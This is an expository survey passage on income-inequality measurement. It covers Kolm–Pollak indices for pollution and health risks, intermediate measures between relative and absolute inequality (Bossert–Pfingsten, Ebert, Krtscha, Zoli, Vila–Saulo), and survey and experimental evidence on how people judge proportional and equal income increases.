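Researchers now use the Kolm–Pollak function for things other than income, such as people's exposure to pollution, their risk of illness and their distance from shops or parks. In these examples more is worse, so the formula needs a change of sign. The equivalent exposure is the level which, if everyone faced it, would be as bad as the actual distribution, and it lies above the mean:

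equivalent exposure = (1/k) · ln[ (1/n) Σᵢ e^(kxᵢ) ]

Translation invariance suits such quantities partly because many of them can be described in two ways, such as the risk of death or the chance of survival. Suppose two people face a 1 percent and a 3 percent risk of death, and a new rule cuts these risks to 0.5 and 2 percent. The Gini coefficient of risk rises from 0.25 to 0.30. But their chances of survival rise from 99 and 97 percent to 99.5 and 98 percent, and the Gini coefficient of survival falls from 0.0051 to 0.0038. Whether the rule increased relative inequality therefore depends on whether one counts deaths or survivors. An absolute index falls in both cases, because the gap shrinks from 2 percentage points to 1.5. The Kolm–Pollak index has the same value under both descriptions, provided the sign in the formula changes with the description.

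The data often cover only part of people's exposure. If a factory adds 1 unit of pollution to one street and 3 to another, the Gini coefficient is 0.25. Including a background level of 10 units, which everyone breathes, lowers it to 0.042. An absolute index is the same with or without the background. It can also handle zeros, which arise when a household lives next to a park, and negative numbers, which arise when a policy raises some people's exposure and lowers others'.

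The main objection to translation invariance for incomes is that a fixed gap matters less as everyone grows richer. This objection is weaker for health risks, because an extra percentage point of risk of death means one more expected death per hundred people, whether the original risk was 1 percent or 10. This reasoning applies to harm but not necessarily to pollutant concentrations. If each additional unit of a pollutant does more damage in dirty air than in clean air, researchers should convert concentrations into health risks before computing the index.

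Kolm–Pollak functions also make it easy to compare groups. Ruiz-Castillo shows that total welfare is the population-weighted average of the groups' welfare, minus the inequality between the groups' equivalent incomes. Suppose two people in one neighbourhood are exposed to 10 and 30 units of pollution, and two people in another are exposed to 20 units each. The average is 20 in both neighbourhoods. With k = 0.1 per unit, the equivalent exposure is 24.3 in the first and 20 in the second. For all four people it is 22.4, which is the two neighbourhoods' average of 22.2 plus 0.2 for the inequality between them.

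A policymaker can also use such functions to choose between treatments. *Functional Sequential Treatment Allocation* (Kock, Preinerstorfer and Veliyev, 2018) studies a policymaker who assigns people to treatments one after another without knowing at first which treatment is best. Most earlier work on this problem aimed to maximize the average outcome. The paper's method can instead maximize the mean minus the absolute Gini, and it also covers Kolm's indices. The paper proves that testing the treatments on an initial group and then committing to the apparent winner does worse, in the worst case, than continuing to learn from each new result.

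## From 1986: measures between the relative and the absolute

Kolm showed with his centrist index that a measure of inequality need not be either relative or absolute. From 1986 economists looked for a simpler compromise, in which inequality stays the same when incomes grow by a specific mixture of proportional increases and equal amounts for everyone.

Subramanian uses his two contradictions to argue for such compromises. Under scale invariance, the income distributions (0, 1) and (0, 100) are equally unequal, which conflicts with the principle that inequality rises when only the richer person gains. Under translation invariance, (0, 1) and (99, 100) are equally unequal, which he thinks conflicts with continuity.

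Subramanian considers the objection that these results are inevitable, because each combines a relative principle with an absolute one. He replies that we should judge each principle on its own merits, without first checking whether it is compatible with the others. Otherwise nobody could learn anything from an impossibility theorem, since the conflict always looks inevitable once it has been proved.

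The reply works for the first contradiction, since the principle about the richer person's gains is attractive in itself, but it is weaker for the second. The standard deviation is both continuous and translation invariant, so the contradiction arises only if two distributions count as similar when they differ by a small percentage, which is already a relative idea.

Any intermediate index avoids both results, since by definition it rises from (0, 1) to (0, 100) and falls from (0, 1) to (99, 100). But the definition does not specify how much it rises or falls.

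### Adding a constant to every income

Bossert and colleagues credit the early work on intermediate measures to Kolm, to Andreas Pfingsten, and to Pfingsten and Walter Bossert together. Pfingsten's 1986 article was about tax changes that are neutral under different concepts of inequality. He and Bossert developed the approach in *Intermediate inequality* (1990). They reasoned that nobody can choose between relative and absolute inequality without a value judgement, and introduced a parameter for the weight of each. Inequality stays the same when every income x becomes

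x + k · (t · x + (1 − t))

Here k is the size of the change and t, between 0 and 1, is the weight on proportional growth. The concept is relative when t = 1 and absolute when t = 0.

For values in between, define c = (1 − t)/t. Then t · x + (1 − t) equals t · (x + c), and adding c to the new income gives

new income + c = (1 + kt) · (x + c)

The change multiplies the sum of each person's income and c by the same number. An index that stays the same under all such changes is therefore a relative index of income plus c, such as the Gini coefficient computed after adding c dollars to everyone's income.

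If t = 0.5 and incomes are in dollars, the constant is one dollar. Adding a dollar to incomes of 10 and 30 hardly changes their ratio, so this apparently even compromise is almost a relative measure. For each value of the constant, the table shows how much of an extra 20 dollars the poorer person in A = (10, 30) must receive for inequality to stay the same. It also gives the corresponding Gini coefficients for A, B = (20, 60) and C = (20, 40).

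| Constant c, in dollars | t | Poorer person's part of 20 new dollars | Index in A | Index in B | Index in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.167 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5.24 | 0.238 | 0.244 | 0.161 |
| 20 | 0.048 | 7.50 | 0.125 | 0.167 | 0.100 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 9.55 | 0.023 | 0.042 | 0.022 |

The poorer person's part is halfway between the relative and absolute answers only when the constant is 20 dollars, which is mean income in A. If mean income is μ and the constant is c, a fraction μ/(μ + c) of each new dollar goes to people in proportion to their present incomes, and the rest goes to everyone equally. With a constant of one dollar, that fraction is 95 percent in A. For any fixed constant, the measure becomes more relative as mean income grows. With a constant of 20 dollars, the fraction is 50 percent in A but 91 percent once mean income reaches 200 dollars.

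The parameter t also depends on the unit of money. If incomes are in cents, t = 0.5 means a constant of one cent. To keep the constant at a dollar, we would have to lower t to 0.0099. Stating the constant with its unit is therefore clearer than stating t.

### Comparing distributions at the same mean

Once we know which changes leave inequality the same, we can adjust two distributions to the same mean before comparing them. Suppose the constant is 20 dollars. Adding it to the incomes in B gives (40, 80), with a mean of 60. A's mean is 20, or 40 with the constant added, so we multiply B's new incomes by two thirds and then subtract 20, which gives (6.7, 33.3). This distribution is as unequal as B. A transfer of 3.3 dollars from the richer person to the poorer would turn it into A, so by the transfer principle B is more unequal than A. The same method turns C into (12, 28), which is less unequal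 than A. With two people, the choice of neutral change and the transfer principle settle every comparison, whatever the formula of the index.

With more people, the transfer principle does not settle every comparison. Ebert thought Bossert and Pfingsten's treatment of the link to welfare was too ad hoc. He adjusted each distribution to a standard mean, then used a welfare function to measure the loss from inequality.

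His method can produce several indices from one welfare function. With log(x + 10), under which equality was a luxury, the loss per person in A, B and C is 1.72, 4.17 and 1.27 dollars, which is Kolm's centrist index with a constant of 10 dollars. Dividing by the mean, as Atkinson did, gives 0.086, 0.104 and 0.042. Dividing by the mean plus 10 dollars gives 0.057, 0.083 and 0.032, and only this version stays the same under Bossert and Pfingsten's neutral changes. All three indices are intermediate and rank distributions with the same mean identically, but they differ in which kind of income growth leaves them unchanged.

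### Ebert's classification

Ebert asked which other changes could be neutral if each turns an income x into ax + b, with the same a and b for everyone and for every distribution. He required that making no change be neutral, that reversing a neutral change be neutral, and that making two neutral changes in succession be neutral. Without these conditions, "equally unequal" would not be a consistent relation.

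The conditions leave very few possibilities. Suppose that two neutral changes turn x into a₁x + b₁ and a₂x + b₂, where neither a₁ nor a₂ is 1. Making both changes multiplies all gaps by a₁a₂, whichever comes first. But the amount added to every income is a₂b₁ + b₂ in one order and a₁b₂ + b₁ in the other. If these amounts differed, adding the difference to every income would be neutral too. We could then shrink all the gaps with one neutral change and restore the mean with others, which contradicts the transfer principle. The two amounts must therefore be equal, and rearranging gives

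b₁ / (a₁ − 1) = b₂ / (a₂ − 1)

The ratio b/(a − 1) thus has the same value, c, for every neutral change. Then b = c(a − 1), and the new income plus c is a · (x + c), as in Bossert and Pfingsten's rule. If a is instead always 1, the concept is the absolute one.

A linear concept of inequality is either absolute or a relative concept applied to income plus a constant. The concept is relative if the constant is zero, intermediate if it is positive, and ultra-rightist if it is negative, as when a subsistence amount is subtracted from income.

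Ebert illustrates the ultra-rightist case with a change from (2,000, 4,000) to (3,000, 7,000), which raises the lower income by 50 percent and the higher one by 75 percent. Subtracting 1,000 from each income (the paper prints 1, but the example requires 1,000) leaves (1,000, 3,000) before the change and (2,000, 6,000) after it, so the ratio is 1 to 3 both times. Ebert expected few people to accept such a concept.

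The theorem, which Ebert revisited in *Coherent inequality views* (2004), implies that a linear compromise between relative and absolute inequality always depends on a sum of money that someone has to choose. Choosing 20 dollars over 200 is as much a value judgement as choosing between relative and absolute inequality. To avoid choosing a sum, economists had to let a and b depend on the distribution.

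### Krtscha's compromise

The mathematician Manfred Krtscha proposed a measure between the relative and the absolute in *A New Compromise Measure of Inequality* (1994). Under this measure, inequality stays the same if people share half of each small gain in total income equally and the other half in proportion to their current incomes. Each gain slightly changes those proportions, so people share the next gain using the new ones. Subramanian describes this process one rupee at a time.

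Suppose that mean income rises by a small amount dμ. A person with income x receives ½ · (x/μ) · dμ from the proportional half and ½ · dμ from the equal half. Her distance from the mean changes by what she receives minus dμ:

d(x − μ) = ½ · (x/μ + 1) · dμ − dμ = ½ · ((x − μ)/μ) · dμ

Everyone's distance from the mean therefore grows at half the percentage rate of the mean itself, and so in proportion to √μ. The squared distances grow in proportion to μ, and so does their average, the variance. Dividing the variance by the mean thus gives a number that does not change:

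Krtscha's measure = (1/nμ) · Σᵢ (xᵢ − μ)²

The measure is 100/20 = 5 in A, 400/40 = 10 in B and 100/30 = 3.33 in C. It rises when all incomes double and falls when everyone's income rises by the same amount. In Subramanian's examples, it is 0.5 for (0, 1), 50 for (0, 100) and 0.0025 for (99, 100). Changing the currency changes its value but not how it ranks distributions.

Krtscha's measure also equals the coefficient of variation times the standard deviation, or 0.5 × 10 in A. Subramanian points out that multiplying any relative index by any absolute one gives an intermediate index, because raising all incomes by the same proportion increases only the absolute factor, while adding the same amount to every income lowers only the relative one.

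The half-and-half rule alone does not single out the variance, so Krtscha had to add other requirements. The Gini coefficient times the absolute Gini, which is 1.25 in A, 2.5 in B and 0.83 in C, also stays the same when people share gains this way. With more than two people, the two products can disagree, as the variance and the Gini coefficient can for distributions with the same mean. In *Some axiomatics of inequality measurement, with specific reference to intermediate indices*, Krtscha (2017) derived his measure again from weaker requirements, including an axiom stronger than unit consistency but weaker than scale invariance. He described the measure as widely employed in applied work, whereas Subramanian had called it sadly under-utilised a year earlier, and it is certainly rare compared with the Gini coefficient.

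Krtscha's measure is harder to connect with welfare. Subtracting it from the mean, as one would with an absolute index, gives 15 in A, 30 in B and 26.7 in C. The difference is homothetic, since doubling all incomes doubles both the mean and the measure. But, like the welfare function recovered from the coefficient of variation, it can fall when someone gains. If three people have 10 dollars each and a fourth person's income rises from 50 to 90, the difference falls from 5 to −10. This is a reason not to subtract Krtscha's measure from the mean, but one can still use the measure just to compare inequality.

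### Shares other than one half

Nothing in the derivation depends on the fraction being one half. If people share a fraction s of each gain in proportion to their incomes and the rest equally, distances from the mean grow in proportion to μ^s. The measure that stays the same is then

variance / μ^(2s)

This is the variance when s = 0, Krtscha's measure when s = 0.5, and the square of the coefficient of variation when s = 1. The table sets A to 1 in each row because values for different s have different units.

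| Fraction s shared in proportion | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 2.83 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.44 |

In 2005, the economist Yoshida generalised Krtscha's compromise with a parameter. Yoshida also adapted the Lorenz curve so that one comparison of curves can cover many indices, as Azpitarte and Alonso-Villar (2012) report in *A Dominance Criterion for Measuring Income Inequality from a Centrist View*.

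Zoli's *Characterizing Inequality Equivalence Criteria* (2012) added a second parameter. The resulting family contains most of the usual criteria, and it can represent people whose view moves from relative to absolute as incomes rise, which Bossert and Pfingsten's rule can't do with a fixed constant. Zoli's *A Note on Progressive Taxation and Inequality Equivalence* (2018) treats Bossert and Pfingsten's rule and the family that includes Krtscha's as special cases of one two-parameter formula. Dividing the variance by (μ + c)^(2s) is a simple way to combine them. Setting s = 1 gives Bossert and Pfingsten's neutral changes, and setting c = 0 gives Krtscha's family.

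The same paper identifies which income taxes reduce inequality on every view from the relative to the absolute. For Krtscha's family, these are the taxes whose average rate never falls as income rises. A 10 percent tax in A leaves (9, 27) and lowers Krtscha's measure from 5 to 4.5, while a tax of 2 dollars each leaves (8, 28) and raises it to 5.56. To keep the measure at 5 while raising the same 4 dollars, the government would have to take 1.49 dollars from the poorer person (15 percent of income) and 2.51 dollars from the richer (8 percent). A centrist must therefore regard a mildly regressive tax as neutral, just as a user of absolute indices must regard a poll tax as neutral.

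### Fixing the split at a starting point

Christian Seidl and Pfingsten kept the neutral changes linear but let them differ between distributions. In their proposal, inequality stays the same if people receive fixed fractions of any new income, such as 40 percent for the poorer person and 60 percent for the richer. With these fractions, (200, 800) is as unequal as (240, 860). But the fractions have no obvious interpretation, and the rule allows two people with the same income to receive different amounts.

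Del Río and Ruiz-Castillo (1996), in *Intermediate Inequality and Welfare*, removed both difficulties by deriving the fractions from a starting distribution. People share a fraction π of all new income in proportion to their starting incomes, and the rest equally. If π = 0.5 and the starting distribution is (200, 800), the poorer person has a fifth of the income. Of 100 new units, she receives 10 from the proportional half and 25 from the equal half, giving (235, 865). For changes from the starting distribution, this is the same as adding a constant of μ(1 − π)/π, where μ is mean income at the start. With π = 0.5 the constant equals the starting mean, so nobody has to specify it as a sum of money.

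A researcher can also leave π unspecified and calculate the value at which the conclusion changes. Suppose incomes grow from A to (20, 50). The Gini coefficient falls from 0.25 to 0.214, while the absolute Gini rises from 5 to 7.5. Sharing two thirds of the 30 new dollars in proportion to the incomes in A and one third equally would have produced the same incomes. Anyone whose π is above two thirds would therefore conclude that inequality fell, and anyone whose π is below it would conclude that inequality rose. Readers learn more from this threshold than from the two Ginis, because they can see how close to the relative view a person must be to think that inequality fell.

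Del Río and Ruiz-Castillo applied the method to household spending in Spain between 1980–81 and 1990–91, when relative inequality fell and absolute inequality rose. Assuming that larger households save a good deal by sharing costs, they found that inequality fell for values of π above 0.90 and rose for values below 0.75, with no clear difference in between. Azpitarte and Alonso-Villar cite later estimates of 0.87 and 0.71 for these limits. Someone who takes a middle view, with π at 0.5, would therefore conclude that inequality rose. Azpitarte and Alonso-Villar found a similar pattern in Australia from 2001 to 2008, when relative inequality of private incomes fell but inequality rose under most intermediate views.

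The method's weakness is that its results depend on the starting distribution. With A as the start and π = 0.5, the distribution (25, 55) is as unequal as A. Suppose incomes then grow to (33, 67), a gap of 34 dollars. If A remains the starting distribution, the neutral gap is 35 dollars, so inequality fell. If (25, 55) is the starting distribution instead, the neutral gap is 33.75 dollars, so inequality rose. Azpitarte and Alonso-Villar insist that a researcher keep the same starting distribution throughout a comparison. This prevents contradictions within a study, but two studies with different base years can still produce conflicting results for the same decade.

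Updating the starting distribution after every small gain gives Krtscha's rule, so the two proposals differ only in how often the proportions change. Over a long period of growth the difference becomes large:

| Rule | As unequal as A at a mean of 40 | As unequal as A at a mean of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Relative | (20, 60) | (200, 600) |
| Bossert and Pfingsten, constant of 1 dollar | (20.5, 59.5) | (209, 591) |
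| Del Río and Ruiz-Castillo, π = 0.5 from A | (25, 55) | (295, 505) |
| Krtscha | (25.9, 54.1) | (355, 445) |
| Absolute | (30, 50) | (390, 410) |

### Staying in the middle as incomes grow

According to *On Intermediate Measures of Inequality* (2004), every intermediate measure that existed at the time tends towards a relative or an absolute one under repeated neutral changes. Yet *New Unit-Consistent Intermediate Inequality Indices* (del Río Otero and Alonso-Villar, 2007) offers indices that keep the same centrist attitude however much incomes increase. The two claims are compatible because "the same attitude" can mean two things.

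It can mean that the poorer person always receives the same number of cents from each new dollar. Under del Río and Ruiz-Castillo's rule, starting from A with π = 0.5, she receives 37.5 cents at every level of income. But at a mean of 400 dollars she already has 36.9 percent of total income, so 37.5 cents is very close to her proportional share. At that point, the rule divides 95 percent of the new dollar in proportion to current incomes and only 5 percent equally.

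It can also mean that people always share half of each new dollar in proportion to their present incomes, as under Krtscha's rule. The poorer person's share of each new dollar then rises from 37.5 cents at the start to 47.2 cents when the mean income reaches 400 dollars, compared with 50 cents under an equal division. Her share rises because incomes become proportionally more equal, so the half shared in proportion to income is divided almost equally.

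No intermediate rule that starts from A can hold both the cents and the split constant, because neutral growth changes people's shares of the total. Azpitarte and Alonso-Villar prefer constant cents, at least for short and medium periods, because Krtscha's rule soon comes close to the absolute view and makes it hard for measured inequality to fall as an economy grows. This describes the rule fairly but is a weak objection, since someone who shares the radicals' view of Grenelle would expect inequality to be hard to reduce when incomes grow. The better reason for caution is that the two rules diverge widely over a century of growth, although both start from an even split.

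### A Gini coefficient that discounts small gaps

A proposal first posted in 2025 reaches an intermediate measure from statistics, without a rule for sharing growth. Vila and Saulo (2026), in *Two Tunable Gini-Type Measures with U-Statistic Estimation*, introduce two variants of the Gini coefficient. One of them, H, is scale invariant. The other, G_p, is neither scale nor translation invariant. It replaces each gap d between two people's incomes with a smaller number:

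(2/k) · ln cosh(kd/2), where k = ln p and p is greater than 1

For small gaps this is about kd²/4, and for large ones it is the gap minus a constant. Small gaps therefore count for proportionally less than large ones. Averaging over all pairs and dividing by twice the mean, as for the ordinary Gini coefficient, gives G_p.

The replacement for each gap is twice Kolm's absolute index for the two people. G_p is therefore Kolm's index averaged over all pairs, including each person paired with himself, and then divided by mean income. With k = 0.1 per dollar, G_p is 0.108 in A, 0.166 in B and 0.072 in C.

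Vila and Saulo prove that G_p increases with p, and that multiplying all incomes by a number c has the same effect on G_p as replacing p with p^c. They also prove that adding the same amount to every income lowers G_p, because it raises the mean without changing the gaps. Together these results make the measure intermediate. As incomes grow in proportion, G_p approaches the ordinary Gini coefficient. If the incomes in A rise tenfold, to (100, 300), G_p is 0.233, compared with an ordinary coefficient of 0.25. Like Bossert and Pfingsten's rule, G_p becomes almost relative in a rich society, and p has to change with the unit of money for the measure to stay the same.

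## From 1992: what people say when asked about proportional and equal increases

Intermediate measures are useful only if some people's view of inequality lies between the relative and the absolute. The economist Frank Cowell began to investigate such views with a questionnaire in 1985, and later put a longer one, written with Yoram Amiel, to 1,108 students in the United States, Britain, Israel and Germany. For *Measurement of Income Inequality*, Amiel and Cowell (1992) wanted respondents who would avoid arithmetic mistakes but had not yet learned the standard answers, so they chose advanced undergraduates with some training in economics who had taken no course on measuring inequality.

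### Doubling incomes and adding a fixed sum

The students first compared pairs of short income lists, given without any currency, and marked the more unequal list or said that both had the same inequality. One question compared (5, 8, 10) with (10, 16, 20), in which every income is doubled. Another compared (5, 8, 10) with (10, 13, 15), in which every income is 5 higher. The lists in the first question are equally unequal on a relative index, and those in the second are equally unequal on an absolute index.

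Barbara Jancewicz later gave a Polish translation to about 130 economics and sociology students in Warsaw and interviewed ten of them about their answers. *Measurement of Income Inequality Re-examined* (Jancewicz, 2016) presents the two groups' results side by side. The percentages do not add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.

| Effect of doubling | Effect of adding 5 | View this fits | Original sample, % | Polish sample, % |
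|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Falls | Relative | 37 | 16 |
| Rises | None | Absolute | 17 | 26 |
| Rises | Falls | Intermediate | 15 | 15 |
| Falls | Falls | Dalton's | 8 | 6 |
| None | None | Both invariances | 9 | 24 |
| Other combinations | | | 15 | 12 |

In the original sample the relative view was the most common, but nearly two thirds of the students did not hold it. The intermediate view was almost as common as the absolute one. A few students agreed with Dalton that proportional and equal increases both reduce inequality. In Warsaw the absolute view was more common than the relative one. Jancewicz suspects that a basic statistics course had some influence on the students, who had learned there that adding a constant to every value does not change the variance.

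A survey that asked only about doubling would have made scale invariance look more popular. About half of the original sample said that doubling left inequality unchanged, but this half includes the 9 percent who said the same about adding 5.

The second part of the questionnaire described the changes in words. One question was what happens to inequality if the "real income" of each person in a society doubles, and each possible answer came with a reason. Inequality might stay the same because each person's share of total income does, rise because those who had more also get more, or fall because more people can now meet their basic needs. Two further questions were about adding a fixed amount to every income and deducting a fixed amount from every income.

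| Change in everyone's income | Sample | Inequality falls, % | Rises, % | Stays the same, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled | Original | 12 | 40 | 47 |
| Doubled | Polish | 15 | 39 | 45 |
| Fixed sum added | Original | 58 | 6 | 35 |
| Fixed sum added | Polish | 38 | 2 | 60 |
| Fixed sum deducted | Original | 7 | 64 | 28 |
| Fixed sum deducted | Polish | 4 | 46 | 50 |

The two samples gave nearly the same answers about doubling all incomes, with four in ten saying that it raises inequality. They differed on adding the same sum to every income, which a majority of the Polish students thought would leave inequality unchanged. When we combine the two answers, 30 percent of the original sample took the relative view, 21 percent the intermediate and 17 percent the absolute. In Warsaw the figures were 16, 18 and 20 percent.

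Other researchers soon repeated the exercise. Ballano and Ruiz-Castillo (1992), in *Searching by questionaire for the meaning of income inequality*, also asked about political attitudes to redistribution, gave more room to intermediate views and systematically checked whether each respondent's answers were consistent. Ueda and Hasegawa (2002), in *Perception of Income Distribution*, surveyed Japanese students, and some of their results differed from Amiel and Cowell's. According to Jancewicz, the follow-up studies of the 1990s, including Ballano and Ruiz-Castillo's, again found low support for the standard axioms and many puzzling answers.

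### How firmly people hold these views

Anyone who accepts both scale and translation invariance as general rules must say that (1,000, 1,001, 1,002) is as unequal as (1,000, 2,000, 3,000). Hardly anyone believes that, yet a quarter of the Polish students answered "the same" to both numerical questions. Some told Jancewicz in the interviews that they had meant "I don't know", which was not an option. Others had looked at each pair separately, seen a resemblance and missed the conflict. When Jancewicz asked them to rank (5, 8, 10), (10, 16, 20) and (10, 13, 15) together, most put the three at different levels of inequality, because they could now compare the two richer lists directly.

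Few students kept to one view. Across the five questions on doubling, adding and deducting, only eight of the Polish students gave the relative answer every time, and only ten gave the absolute answer every time. In both samples, 19 percent gave conflicting answers about adding and deducting a fixed sum, although each change reverses the other. One student conceded that inequality should logically stay the same after a deduction, but felt that it would be higher if people who had lived in peace now had to count every penny. That worry is reasonable, but it concerns hardship and social tension more than the distance between incomes.

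The reasons printed beside the answers also affected responses. One student changed an answer about doubling because the reason given for it seemed an improper way to think. Amiel and Cowell had included the reasons to show respondents that other people held these views, but admitted that they did not know how much the reasons influenced the answers.

The transfer principle received no more support than scale invariance. Clark and D'Ambrosio (2022) call it the key axiom in measuring inequality, and relative, absolute and intermediate indices all depend on it. Amiel and Cowell tested it by comparing (1, 4, 7, 10, 13) with (1, 5, 6, 10, 13), where the person with 7 has given 1 to the person with 4. This transfer lowers the Gini coefficient from 0.343 to 0.331, but only 35 percent of the students said that inequality had fallen, and 42 percent said that it had risen. When asked about such a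 transfer in words, 60 percent agreed that it reduces inequality.

Jancewicz's interviews help to explain the gap. Most of the students had not noticed that a transfer had turned the first list into the second. They saw that the first list had regular steps, and that the second broke this pattern and left the poorest person further behind the next poorest. Kolm had raised a similar doubt in 1999, pointing out that a transfer can separate its recipient from people who remain poor. When Jancewicz showed the students that their two answers conflicted, they reluctantly either withdrew their support for the principle or changed their judgement of the lists.

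Someone who thinks these results refute scale invariance, because most students rejected it, must say the same of the transfer principle. They would then have no absolute or intermediate index to use instead of a scale-invariant one.

### Inequality and welfare

Respondents who say that doubling incomes reduces inequality because more people can meet their needs may mean only that the richer society is better. Harrison and Seidl (1994), in *Perceptional Inequality and Preferential Judgments*, tried to separate judgements of inequality from preferences by asking for both. They collected 1,773 questionnaires from students at five German universities. The students' rankings of distributions by inequality differed substantially from their rankings by preference. They often preferred a distribution they had judged more unequal if it gave everyone a higher income, whether the increase was proportional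 or equal.

Harrison and Seidl conclude that people accept more inequality in return for higher incomes. The students' answers thus have the same structure as the welfare functions behind absolute indices, under which growth from A = (10, 30) to B = (20, 60) raises both inequality and welfare. The study also shows that people can tell inequality from welfare when asked about both, but not that they do so when asked only about inequality.

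### Experiments with pay rises and growth

Psychologists and economists have since varied one feature of the question at a time. In *A 20% income increase for everyone?* (Lembregts and Pandelaere, 2014), an equal percentage rise for everyone led people to perceive more inequality. The effect persisted when buying power was held constant and when the currency was fictitious, so habits formed with familiar money cannot explain it. In a third experiment, the percentage rise also affected feelings of envy and fairness.

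A proportional rise in all incomes that leaves buying power unchanged is only a change of unit, so it affects neither relative nor absolute indices of real income. People who perceive more inequality in this case are reacting to larger numbers. Their perception therefore supports Kolm's radicals, who thought that a 13 percent rise for all had made French incomes more unequal, less than it first appears to. The same reaction may explain some of the support for the absolute view in the questionnaires, although the verbal question specified real income.

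In *People weigh salaries more than ratios in judgments of income inequality*, Ziano, Lembregts and Pandelaere (2022) found that this emphasis on amounts extends to judgements of fairness and demands for redistribution. This may be because readers see a salary on the page but have to work out a ratio. If so, the result reflects what catches people's attention, and they might answer differently if the ratio were printed too. In a survey experiment on wealth inequality reported in *Communication matters* (2023), ratings of fairness fell more steeply as inequality increased when respondents saw it in absolute rather than relative terms.

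Kaiser (2023), in *Growth and Inequality*, examined whether the growing gap affects how people vote. Participants recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, were in groups of seven. Each group had two poor members with 1 dollar each in experimental money, three middle-class members with 4 dollars each and two rich members with 7 dollars each. Every income grew by 25 percent a round for 30 rounds, bringing them to 808, 3,231 and 5,655 dollars. The rich still had seven times as much as the poor, but the gap between them had grown from 6 dollars to 4,847.

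Participants first predicted the final incomes. They underestimated the growth in the absolute gap but were much better at predicting that relative inequality would stay the same. They then learned their own class and chose a tax rate for redistributing the group's income. Some saw the results of a tax applied to their own forecasts, and others saw the true figures, which were usually larger. The two groups chose the same tax rates, except for participants who misjudged what redistribution would cost them personally.

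The result fits voters who care about absolute inequality as well as it fits voters who care only about relative inequality. When all incomes double, a given tax rate costs a rich voter twice as many dollars and narrows the gap by twice as many dollars. A voter who weighs dollars of her own income against dollars of inequality will therefore choose the same rate as before. In a second experiment, Kaiser let richer members' incomes grow faster, so that relative inequality rose too. Participants underestimated this rise, and their mistake again made no difference to the tax rate they chose unless it led them to think that they would gain from redistribution. Preferred tax rates are therefore weak evidence of which kind of inequality people have in mind.

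### Views that depend on the level of income

Ebert surveys the early questionnaire studies and reports that they all conclude that no concept of inequality is universally accepted. He adds that attitudes depend on the size of incomes, with some people accepting the relative concept at low incomes and the absolute one at high incomes, and others the reverse. People who disagree about whether a relative gap is worse in a poor society or a rich one could well disagree in this way too.

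Suppose that Ana takes the relative view until mean income reaches 100 dollars a day and the absolute view from then on, while Ben does the opposite. Starting from A = (10, 30), this is what each would regard as equally unequal:

| | At a mean of 100 | At a mean of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, relative then absolute | (50, 150) | (350, 450) |
| Ben, absolute then relative | (90, 110) | (360, 440) |

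In a questionnaire about low incomes, Ana would appear to support relative indices and Ben absolute ones. In one about high incomes, the reverse would be true. If the questionnaire compared A only with societies whose mean income is 400 dollars, both would appear to hold an intermediate view, and their neutral distributions would be almost the same. Each is consistent, but a researcher who pooled answers from different income levels could easily conclude that they contradict themselves.

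Of the intermediate measures, Bossert and Pfingsten's rule comes close to Ben's view, while Ana's requires a more flexible family such as Zoli's.

Amiel and Cowell's numerical questions cannot distinguish such people, because the lists of incomes gave no currency or indication of living standards. Some of Jancewicz's interviewees supplied these details themselves. One student took an income of 1 to mean 1 zloty, while others took it to mean 100 or 1,000. Students whose views depend on the level of income would then have given different answers because they imagined different societies, even if they agreed about each one. Some students who multiplied the numbers to make them easier to picture also said that multiplying incomes changes inequality, so they had answered a different question from the one they were asked.

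Using realistic amounts in local currency would remove this ambiguity, but respondents would bring in their own ideas of what counts as a basic need or a respectable income, and researchers would find it harder to compare countries. Amiel and Cowell avoided currencies for these reasons.

### What public opinion can settle

Most of this evidence comes from students or from people recruited online, and their answers change with the wording of the question. The percentages are therefore poor estimates of what any country's population thinks. Even a large and stable majority would not show how inequality ought to affect social welfare, because people can be wrong about ethics, and many of these respondents had thought about the question for only a few minutes.

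The surveys are more useful against the claim that scale invariance is obvious, or part of what "inequality" means. If it were, students with some economics would seldom say that doubling all real incomes raises inequality, yet 40 percent of Amiel and Cowell's sample did. *Thinking About Inequality* (Amiel and Cowell 1999) later asked whether economists' concept of inequality is "a thing apart, perpetuated through serial brainwashing" in the way they study and teach the subject. The questionnaires cannot establish how economists came to their view, but they do show that economists have to argue for scale invariance.

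One reply to the objection that majorities don't settle ethical questions is that an index used in public debate should match what the public means by inequality. Amiel (1998), in *The subjective approach to the measurement of income inequality*, observes that every measure involves value judgements, explicit or not, and Jancewicz argues that policymakers care about inequality mainly because citizens do. A newspaper report that inequality has fallen, based on a correct Gini coefficient, can mislead a reader who thinks of inequality as the gap in dollars, because that gap may have widened. Martin Ravallion, in *What might explain today's conflicting narratives on global inequality?* (2018), considers it unlikely that the public would widely endorse scale invariance, and asks for more clarity about concepts in debates on world inequality.

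This reply is persuasive about communication, but it doesn't favour replacing relative indices with absolute ones. In the original sample, the absolute view had less than half the support of the relative view on the numerical questions, so an absolute index presented simply as "inequality" would mislead even more readers. It would be better to publish both and say what each measures.

Economists also cannot treat the public's view as fixed before they choose an index, because the index can change that view. In *The Metric is the Message?*, Siniakova, Sund and van der Weele (2026) showed 1,246 Americans the full income distributions of six countries, two of them fictitious. Some participants also saw the Gini coefficient, while others saw the income share of the richest tenth, the share of the poorest 40 percent, or the ratio of those two shares. A control group saw only the distribution.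 Compared with the control group, seeing the Gini coefficient lowered perceived inequality by 0.45 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while seeing the top tenth's share raised it by 0.26 points.

Participants also set a tax rate, knowing that one person's choice would determine real payments to workers. Those who saw the top tenth's share chose rates about 3.5 percentage points higher than those who saw the Gini coefficient, roughly the effect of raising the distribution's Gini coefficient by 0.12 to 0.17. All four statistics are relative, so the experiment does not test scale invariance. But it shows that people judge the same incomes differently depending on which statistic accompanies them, and people who have read about Gini coefficients for decades may have formed their idea of inequality partly from that measure.

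## 2007: depending on income levels without depending on the currency

Measuring incomes in cents instead of dollars should not change which of two societies ranks as more unequal. A scale-invariant index always meets this requirement, which is the best technical argument for using one. Burrell counts scale invariance among the most intuitively reasonable requirements for a measure of concentration, and *Quantifying redundancies and synergies with measures of inequality* (2024) gives "unit invariance" as another name for it.

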